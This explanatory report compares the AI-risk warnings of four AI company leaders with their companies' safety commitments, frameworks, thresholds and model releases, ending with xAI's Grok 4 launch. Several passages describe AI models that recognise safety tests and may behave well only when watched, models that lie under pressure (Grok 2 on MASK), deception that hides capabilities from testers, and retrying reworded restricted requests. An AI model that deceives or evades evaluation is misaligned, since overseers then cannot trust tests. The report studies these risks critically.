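# AI Leaders' Risk Warnings and Their Companies' Conduct: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Compared

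## The four leaders, their companies and the promises they signed

Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind run four of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems. All four have said publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Their companies have also made written promises about how they will handle the danger, some on their own and some alongside competitors at the request of governments. Critics of each company say that its conduct falls short of what its leader says. That charge needs careful judgment, because a company can keep all its written promises and still act far less cautiously than its leader's warnings would suggest.

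### Who runs the companies and who owns them

The four companies' histories are linked, and three of them exist partly because their founders did not trust whoever was ahead in AI at the time.

Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They aimed to build general machine intelligence and use it for science, and Legg in particular already regarded such a machine as a serious danger. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. The combined unit, wholly owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes the Gemini models.

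Altman and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They started it in 2015 partly because they worried that Google would otherwise reach powerful AI first and alone. It began as a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Musk left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and in October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of others besides its shareholders. At that point the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints every director and can replace any of them. Altman reportedly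 took no shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

Those percentages are probably out of date. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reportedly another $11 billion in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It plans to list on the stock market in 2027.

Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he and several colleagues left after disagreements about the company's direction and approach to safety. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They believed that a company could study the dangers of frontier AI properly only if it built such systems itself, and that its example might push competitors to be more careful. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Citing the prospectus,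 Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon then held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. The seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Under the structure Anthropic proposed in October, that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

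Musk launched xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 as a rival to OpenAI and Google. He argued that the safest AI would be one curious to understand the universe, because it would find a world with people more interesting than one without them. This is a safety purpose of a sort, but it rests on a guess about what a future AI would value and does not commit xAI to any particular procedure.

xAI has changed hands, on paper, more than any of the others. It merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025 and then with his rocket company SpaceX early in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, noted that sceptics saw the second merger as a way to pay for xAI's enormous needs in chips and electricity. SpaceX went public in June, raising $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, as 杨 (2026), in *xAI 正式更名为 SpaceXAI，全新 logo 同步上路*, reported. In July xAI took the name SpaceXAI, according to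 Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. By October Musk was floating yet another name, as Lange (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*, reported.

The four leaders do not have equal power over what their companies do. Musk founded and runs the firm that owns xAI. Amodei shares control with six co-founders and answers to a board mostly chosen by a trust. Altman sits on a foundation board whose other members could dismiss him. Hassabis heads one part of a much larger corporation, where other people make most of the lobbying and product decisions. So if Google acts against something Hassabis has said, that is weaker evidence about him than the same conduct at xAI would be about Musk.

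The four companies are also less separate than their rivalry suggests. Google holds a stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic is due to pay it at least $121.3 billion for computing between 2026 and 2033, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its Colossus data centre, and Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, according to 杨.

### Four terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Official texts have set the threshold differently, which affects which models a promise covers. The commitments that the White House announced in July 2023 applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a scope that GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* singled out as notable. Read literally, this excluded a model only slightly weaker than the industry's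 best. For companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to any model stronger than the company's own previous best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. On the company's own benchmark results, it fell just short of its main competitors' leading models (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*). If xAI had signed, the July wording would not have covered such a model, but the September wording would have, provided it beat earlier versions of Grok.

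A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It includes thresholds, which are the test results or levels of capability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or stop. For example, a threshold might be the point where a model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. Staff test each new model for that ability. If the model has it, the company must take the steps set out in the framework before release, such as adding filters that block the help or tightening security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

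The company publishes a model card, also called a system card, with the model. The card describes the model's capabilities, the tests and their results, and the safeguards. Outsiders often rely mainly on this card to check whether a company followed its own framework, so a card that is late or lacks detail makes the company's other promises harder to verify.

### What the companies signed

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Three sets of joint commitments matter most for comparing the four companies.

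| Commitment | What a signatory promised | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | To test models for dangers, guard them against theft and report on them publicly | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | To publish a safety framework with thresholds, and in the extreme to build or release nothing that would exceed them | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
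| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2025 | To follow set practices on documentation, copyright and severe risks as a way of complying with EU law | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed the safety and security chapter only |

The White House commitments contain eight promises. Signatories promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four promises concerned labelling AI-generated content, reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do, researching harms to society, and using AI on problems such as disease and climate change. None of the eight required a company to hold back a model that failed its tests.

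Seven companies signed on July 21, 2023, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. xAI's absence from the first round means little, since Musk had announced the company only nine days before. xAI did not join in either later round, but the list of signatories does not show whether the White House asked it to.

The Seoul commitments went much further. Sixteen companies agreed to them on May 21, 2024, the first day of an international meeting called the AI Seoul Summit.

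Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain what the company would do if risks reached them. The strongest clause, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

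The clause is weakened by letting each company set its own thresholds. Governments and other "trusted actors" were to have some input, but nobody outside the company had to approve the result. Signatories could also change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes in public. Even so, all four companies jointly accepted, in principle, that they might have to stop. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise as a commitment to halt dangerous models, but added that regulation would have to accompany it. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, who likewise called the commitments a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

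The EU code is voluntary only in that companies can choose whether to sign it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU whether they sign or not. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three of the code's chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the law's transparency and copyright requirements.

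xAI said that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and it accused the rest of the code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported. In fairness to xAI, the chapter it accepted is the one that deals with the most severe risks, and Meta refused the whole code. But the transparency chapter covers the documentation of models, so xAI's choice does leave it with fewer promises about disclosure than the other three.

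### Two gaps between words and conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies twice a year. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that safety rhetoric outpaces behaviour, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as cases where the leaders' public messages diverge from what the companies do commercially and in politics. That finding compares what leaders say with what their companies do. Written promises fall between the two, so it helps to compare the leaders' statements with the promises first, and then the promises with the companies' conduct.

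The warning-to-promise gap is the difference between what a leader's warning would call for and what the company has promised in writing. The promise-to-conduct gap is the difference between those written promises and what the company does.

Alder and Birch are two invented companies whose leaders both say that AI could help someone start a pandemic that kills millions. Alder promises only to publish a model card within 60 days of each release. Its staff discover that a new model gives beginners usable help in growing a dangerous virus. Alder releases the model the next morning. It still keeps its promise, because on day 59 it publishes an accurate card that describes the problem.

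Birch promises that two outside laboratories will test every model for eight weeks before release. One laboratory drops out, a competitor launches a product, and Birch releases its model after six weeks of testing by the remaining laboratory. In that time the laboratory finds the same problem with viruses, Birch blocks the dangerous answers, and the laboratory confirms that the block works. Birch has broken its promise on both the number of laboratories and the length of testing, but it has still acted far more carefully than Alder.

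A ranking based only on broken promises would put Alder first and give every company a reason to promise as little as possible. But broken promises still matter, because governments and customers may have relied on Birch's promise of eight weeks of testing, and a company that cuts testing short under pressure once may do so again when the consequences are worse.

The first gap is harder to measure, because people disagree about what a warning calls for. Some may conclude that a leader who fears catastrophe should stop building, while others may accept the leader's usual answer, that having a careful company at the frontier is better than leaving it to careless ones. The second gap can sometimes be measured by checking dates and documents, but vague promises are hard to check. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score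 the signatories, because the original wording gave no clear test of success. The signatories scored 53% on average. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a low score could mean either that a company broke a promise or that it kept one without disclosing it.

A company can also close the second gap by weakening its promise instead of changing its conduct, but the promise is then further from its leader's warning. It is therefore fairer to judge the company against the promise in force when it acted, and to count a later weakening as a change in the first gap.

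## What the four leaders have said about the dangers of AI

Measuring the gap between the leaders' warnings and their companies' promises starts with the warnings, some of which commit a leader to more than others. A company could do almost anything without contradicting its leader's warning that "AI could be very dangerous". When a leader names a particular danger, puts a probability on it and expects it within a few years, the company has something specific that it can act on or fail to act on.

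### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Three of the four leaders have signed the same warning. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for scientists and business leaders to endorse: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman and Hassabis among the signatories. The longer list in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Amodei and senior colleagues of all three.

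Musk did not sign. The Next Web (2023) called him "a notable absentee", since he had been warning about AI for years. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are on the list. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, so either they signed after that or the Center updated their job titles.

In March, Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, as Good Morning America (2023) reported. The letter asked much more of companies than the one-sentence May statement did, so there is little reason to think he was less worried than the others. Altman had criticised the letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Fortune (2023) remarked that the May statement, which he did sign, was hardly more nuanced but did drop the pause. The May statement gives no probability or date and doesn't tell anyone in particular what to do, so a signature shows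 little more than that a leader considers extinction a real possibility that deserves great effort to prevent.

### Musk: the longest record

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes his guess, at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium on October 24, that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". He also said that people working on AI were "summoning the demon", and compared them to the character in a horror story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, noted that the remarks were unusually forceful.

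Musk gave no date and did not explain how the harm would happen. But the image clearly implies that a builder's confidence in his safeguards is little evidence that they will work. In 2014 Musk was warning about other people, although he had already invested in AI companies. The warning has applied to him since 2023, when he founded xAI.

His later warnings were a little more specific. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that training AI to be deceptive was one path to an "AI dystopia". The Future of Life Institute, which collects the leaders' statements for its *AI Safety Index*, records two of his estimates. In September 2023 Musk told US senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", and at a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. These estimates don't show that he changed his mind, because AI could go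 bad in many ways that leave most people alive.

By 2025 Musk's tone had changed more than his estimate of the risk. After releasing Grok 4 that July, he said the outcome would most likely be good. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that in the long term AI will be in charge, "not humans".

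Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the company's turn away from its nonprofit origins came to trial in 2026. Musk warned the jurors that AI "could kill us all". He had a reason to stress the danger, since he was accusing a rival of betraying its mission, so the testimony alone would be weak evidence of his views. But it is consistent with what he had been saying for twelve years.

### Altman: from extinction to "manageable"

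Altman's early warnings were at least as severe. In early 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, he wrote in a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as the release of an engineered virus, were more certain to happen, but he did not expect them to kill everyone. His claim was therefore mainly about how bad the worst case would be. In the same year, according to the Future of Life Institute, he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", though the string of hedges suggests that he was at least half joking.

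In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a post he published for OpenAI that year, he committed the company to proceeding as if the risks were "existential".

Altman's writing became much more optimistic from 2024. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) contrasted Amodei's fears about jobs with Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age*, in which he imagined a lamplighter from the past amazed by today's prosperity. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman predicted that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly. The Future of Life Institute judged that he had become "slightly more optimistic", which seems an understatement. OpenAI's models became far more capable over the same years, so if he still held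 his 2015 view, he would probably sound more worried, unless he thought that methods of control had improved even faster.

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He also said that "we probably need superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) to work out new ways of governing it. The Future of Life Institute objected that this leaves the governing to the systems that need to be governed. If good institutions can come only after superintelligence, the world depends until then on whatever controls the companies themselves have built, which makes OpenAI's own safeguards more important.

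Altman has avoided giving a probability, beyond allowing that it is above zero.

### Amodei: the most detailed warnings, and a much-quoted 25%

Amodei's warnings have been specific from early on. At a Fortune conference in July 2023, he warned that AI could become too independent for people to control (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). Later that month, he told US senators that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years.

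The period covered by that forecast ended in July 2026, so it is one of the few that can already be compared with events. Amodei says it was roughly right. In January 2026 he wrote that, according to Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, AI might double or triple a person's chance of success in several of the relevant areas. Anthropic had by then put stronger safeguards on its leading models for this reason. He also acknowledged that criminals had used AI in other kinds of attack but not yet in a biological one. The measurements come from his own company and cover what AI makes possible, not what anyone has tried to do.

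Amodei's best-known risk estimate is 25%, and writers often cite it loosely. The earliest firmly dated source is an Axios event in Washington on September 17, 2025, where an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios noted that he had used the figure before.

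CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe* attributes to Dario Amodei an earlier estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. He gave the estimate in an interview, probably the one with the podcaster Logan Bartlett in October 2023. If so, the widely quoted 25% is the top of his original range. The Future of Life Institute credits the 25% to his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, but the essay contains no such estimate.

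When Amodei was asked about doom, he gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, which could include a lasting dictatorship or an attack that kills millions. People often misquote this as a probability of extinction. His two percentages also add up to 100, which leaves no room for a middling future. The number is better read as a sign of serious worry than as a forecast.

The essay itself appeared on January 26, 2026, and runs to about 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country in about 2027 and work many times faster than everyone else. A national security adviser would have five worries about such a country:

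- It might have aims of its own and the power to impose them.
- Terrorists or lone killers might hire its people to cause destruction.
- A government or company might use it to seize power.
- It might throw huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth.
- The speed of change might destabilise societies in ways that nobody has foreseen.

He is most specific about biological weapons. He argues that the skill to release a plague and the desire to kill at random now rarely occur in the same person. An AI that guides an unskilled person through each step, over weeks or months, would remove that protection. He believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process.

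He is more moderate about loss of control than many people who share his concern. He rejects the argument that AI trained to pursue goals will inevitably seek power, because in his experience neat theories are poor at predicting how AI systems behave. His own argument, which needs fewer assumptions, is that training is unpredictable, some of the strange behaviour it produces will be persistent and destructive, and more capable systems can do more damage. Testing may not catch the problem in time. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during some safety tests that it was being tested, and a model that can do this might behave well only during tests.

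Amodei thought that AI at this level might be one or two years away and would very probably arrive within a few years. He thought the odds of coming through safely were good if people acted decisively. He listed those who might abuse such power, starting with China's government, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He admitted that naming AI companies was awkward for him as the head of one.

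Amodei's warnings have become more urgent. He wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023. In June 2026 he returned to the subject of speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei has also warned since 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Musk has predicted that AI and robots will replace all jobs, but he presents this as making work optional.

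### Hassabis: steady concern without a number

Hassabis has changed his message least. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He said countries had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI.

In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, saying it could do good but could also be "terribly destructive". He said that artificial general intelligence was a "handful of years away". He singled out deception by AI systems as "incredibly dangerous" and encouraged government safety institutes to investigate it. A system that deceives its testers could hide its other dangerous abilities, making the tests for those abilities unreliable.

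The Future of Life Institute also quotes Hassabis's interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which he said that nobody could yet be sure "how controllable" superintelligence would be, and that the problems might prove harder than people now guess. He thought understanding the risks would take about ten times more effort as developers got closer to general intelligence. Like Altman, he has avoided giving a percentage for the chance of catastrophe.

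### The leader's voice and the company's

The leaders and their companies do not always talk about AI's dangers in the same way. The difference is widest at xAI. The Future of Life Institute judged that Musk talks about extreme risks and the company does not, though this judgment leaves out formal safety frameworks, and xAI has published one. A reader who followed only xAI's announcements would not learn that Musk sees a 10% to 20% chance of things going bad. Because Musk has so much control over xAI, it is reasonable to treat his warnings as warnings about its products too.

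That step is harder at Google. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, has the final say there and mostly talks about opportunity, while Demis Hassabis, who talks about catastrophe, runs one of its divisions. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Pichai said that the biggest risk "could be missing out". A year later, at the summit in India, he talked about unequal access to technology and changes to work. The Future of Life Institute concludes that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and that Google's do not. This is slightly overstated, since Axios reported that Pichai told Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about the doom scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

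OpenAI now sounds more worried than its chief executive. In a statement in November 2025, five months after *The Gentle Singularity*, the company called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". It said nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", which means making them reliably do what people intend. In 2026 OpenAI proposed that governments prepare "containment playbooks" for AI systems that copy themselves and are hard to recall. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better methods.

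Anthropic's staff can be blunter than Amodei. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Unlike Musk and Amodei, Hubinger specified both the outcome and the time frame for his estimate.

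Hubinger posted this shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, and many people took it for a gaffe or for marketing, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Marketing cannot explain all the warnings, because Musk gave his best-known ones nine years before he launched xAI, and Altman wrote his blog post before OpenAI existed. Statements from people who now sell AI are harder to interpret. Outsiders cannot determine what the speakers privately believe, but they can ask what a company would do if it believed what its leader says.

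### What the warnings would require

A useful way to judge the companies is to accept, for the sake of argument, their leaders' usual case for building AI at all, then consider what those leaders' warnings would require of a company that keeps building it.

Even a cautious reading of the numbers would justify substantial precautions. Musk's lower figure is 10%. Suppose that AI "going bad" means an event that kills one person in a hundred, or about 80 million people. If one company's precautions removed only a hundredth of the risk, lowering the chance from 10% to 9.9%, they would save 80,000 lives on average (0.001 × 80 million). Every assumption here except the 10% is invented, and the benefit disappears if a delay merely sends customers to a more careless competitor. But a company that accepted anything like these figures would hold back a product for some weeks to finish testing it.

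The specific warnings point to specific conduct.

| Warning | Who has given it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| AI could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon | Amodei | Test each frontier model for this before release, block such help, and protect the weights from theft |
| AI could deceive people, including its testers | Musk, Amodei, Hassabis | Test for deception directly, let outsiders test too, and publish bad results as well as good ones |
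| People may be unable to control far more capable AI | Musk, Amodei, Hassabis, OpenAI as a company | Decide in advance which results would stop training or release, and give someone the power to stop it |
| Such AI may arrive within a few years | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Have the safeguards working before the capability appears |
| The danger ranks with pandemics, nuclear war or climate change | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Support rules and coordination that bind everyone, and do not lobby to weaken them |
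| AI companies could themselves abuse their power | Amodei | Accept outside scrutiny and real limits on the company's own leaders |

If understanding the risks takes ten times more effort as general intelligence approaches, as Demis Hassabis has said, Google DeepMind's spending on safety research should be rising steeply. Altman's softer tone may leave it unclear whether he still holds his 2015 view, but OpenAI's November 2025 statement is recent and demanding enough to judge the company by. Musk has said he is reconciled to a bad outcome, but that does not reduce what xAI should do in response to his warnings, because the other people who would suffer that outcome have not agreed to it.

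All four companies should be judged against the same dangers, because the dangers come from the technology, whoever describes them. If a model at a certain level of capability can help someone make a virus, that is true of Grok as much as of Claude, and xAI needs the same tests as Anthropic even if Musk has never mentioned viruses. Judging each company only by its own leader's words would hold Anthropic to a stricter standard than xAI, because Amodei's warnings are precise and Musk's are vague.

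## Safety frameworks, tests and reports before release

A warning can affect a product launch only if the company names a danger, sets a threshold for it, tests each new model against that threshold, publishes the results and bases its release decision on them. Weakness in one step can undo the rest. For example, a company that tests thoroughly but has no threshold can release a model despite an alarming result, and even a company with a strict threshold can miss the danger if its test measures the wrong thing.

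All four companies have published a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the industry's frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that had published one, including these four.

The lists of dangers have also become more alike. In the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four. Both companies signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which sets out these dangers, and xAI cites it in its footnotes.

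The code seems to have influenced what OpenAI tests for. In April 2025 the company took persuasion off the list of dangers it tests for before release, and said it would deal with manipulation through its rules for users. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that decision. OpenAI has since put manipulation back on the list.

### Where each company draws the line

Biological weapons make a fair comparison, because every framework covers them.

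| Company | When a model crosses the line | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": it gives real help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological threat. "Critical": it helps an expert create a new and highly dangerous one | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic | Lower threshold: it significantly helps people with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon. Higher threshold: it helps skilled teams make a new and worse kind | Filters that block dangerous answers, and tighter security for the model's weights, with more at the higher threshold |
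| Google DeepMind | It gives people with modest resources enough help to add severe harm | A review of the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| xAI, August 2025 to June 2026 | It answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions on biology and chemistry | No release, with an exception where benefits outweigh the risk |
| xAI, since June 2026 | xAI judges the risk unacceptable, by a standard it has not published | No release until xAI judges the risk acceptable |

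OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their thresholds by what an attacker could achieve with the model. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These thresholds address the right concern, but applying them takes judgment, because two honest experts could disagree about whether the same test results show that the model gave an attacker "significant" help.

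xAI's old threshold counted how often the model answered questions it should refuse. Anyone with the list of questions could check that. But the number does not respond to what the model knows. A feeble model and one that could guide a whole weapons programme would both pass if they refused 96 questions in 100, although the four answers that slipped through would matter far more in the second case.

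OpenAI's threshold has a different weakness, because the April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even with these conditions, a less careful competitor could influence what OpenAI requires of itself.

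### xAI's framework, from draft to third version

xAI met the Seoul commitments' deadline of February 2025 with an eight-page draft. According to *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development". It also failed to explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards, which was a core part of what the company had signed.

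xAI said in the draft that it would publish a revised version within three months, which meant by May 10, 2025. The day passed without a word on the company's official channels. The revision came on August 20, 102 days late.

The draft did not cover Grok 3 or Grok 4 because both were already in development when it appeared. In a later disclosure about its training data, xAI said it began training both models in about September 2024. For fifteen months after Seoul, xAI had no framework in force for any model it was selling.

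The August document (xAI, 2025) was a real policy, focused on requests that could foreseeably lead to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. xAI identified five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon, from planning an attack to laboratory methods for growing and altering pathogens, and filtered conversations that involved them. Outside specialists, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, helped choose the steps. xAI also set two numerical thresholds for release, one for honesty and one for restricted questions.

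xAI set none for cyberattacks. Outside assessments had found its models less capable than a professional hacker, so it relied on training them to refuse. It judged the risk from nuclear and radiological weapons acceptable, reasoning that its models had probably not learned secret information and that governments guard the materials closely. Both judgments were reasonable for the models of the time, but xAI did not specify what result would change them.

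In December, xAI (2025) reissued the policy under a new name to comply with California's SB 53. It kept both numbers and added a promise to review catastrophic risks before using a model extensively inside the company.

The June 2026 version removed the numbers, the names of the tests and the list of five steps towards a weapon. It refers to "risk tiers" and "acceptance criteria" for each danger but does not describe them. But xAI now promises to run a full risk assessment at least once a year, and its security plan must consider spies working for governments. Earlier versions claimed only to keep out thieves without state backing.

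The EU code requires signatories to give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but lets them publish only summaries, so xAI may have numerical thresholds that the public cannot see. If so, outsiders can no longer check whether xAI breaks them.

All three versions of xAI's framework since August 2025 call the exact scenarios for losing control of AI "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". This is compatible with believing that the danger is likely, but the framework shows little sign of the alarm in Musk's own warnings.

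### What xAI's two thresholds would let through

xAI based its honesty threshold on a test called MASK. Testers first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes. Then they ask again under pressure to lie, for example with instructions that favour a false answer. The model counts as dishonest on a question if it holds a consistent belief and openly contradicts it. xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest on fewer than half the questions.

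xAI and SecureBio built a private set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions it should refuse.

| Threshold | Most failures a passing model could have in 100 cases | In 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions | 49 | 499 |
| Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | 4 | 49 |

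The honesty threshold is even looser than it looks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that a model that does not lie on a question has not necessarily told the truth. It may have dodged the question, refused to answer or had no settled belief. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions, was honest on 14% and did something else on the remaining 23%. A model that lied on 49% and also did something else on 23% would have been honest on only 28%, yet it would have met xAI's threshold.

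Stein-Perlman also doubted that MASK measures the right thing. It tests whether a model will lie when someone pushes it to support a particular conclusion. It would not catch the deception that worries Hassabis and Amodei, because a model that could recognise MASK as a test might answer honestly throughout. xAI acknowledged in its framework that a system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

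That criticism seems right to me as far as it goes, but MASK is not useless.

A model that readily lies under pressure is harder to supervise, whatever the cause. The weakness is mostly in the threshold xAI chose.

The threshold for restricted questions is stricter, but 4% is still high if someone keeps trying. If each reworded request had an independent 4% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one answer about a third of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34), and fifty attempts would 87% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused once will often refuse again. The company can also ban the user. A single answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and the person Amodei worries about needs help at every stage for weeks, so a low answer rate would hinder that person a good deal.

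### Grok 4: the release came first

Musk unveiled Grok 4 late on July 9, 2025, in a livestream about its high benchmark scores (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). xAI published no safety report with the model. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI appeared to be breaking with industry standards, and noted that the company had promised at Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments.

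Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called xAI's release of Grok 4 reckless. He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had problems with how they released models, but said they at least did some safety testing and wrote it up. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had the results and chose not to publish them at launch.

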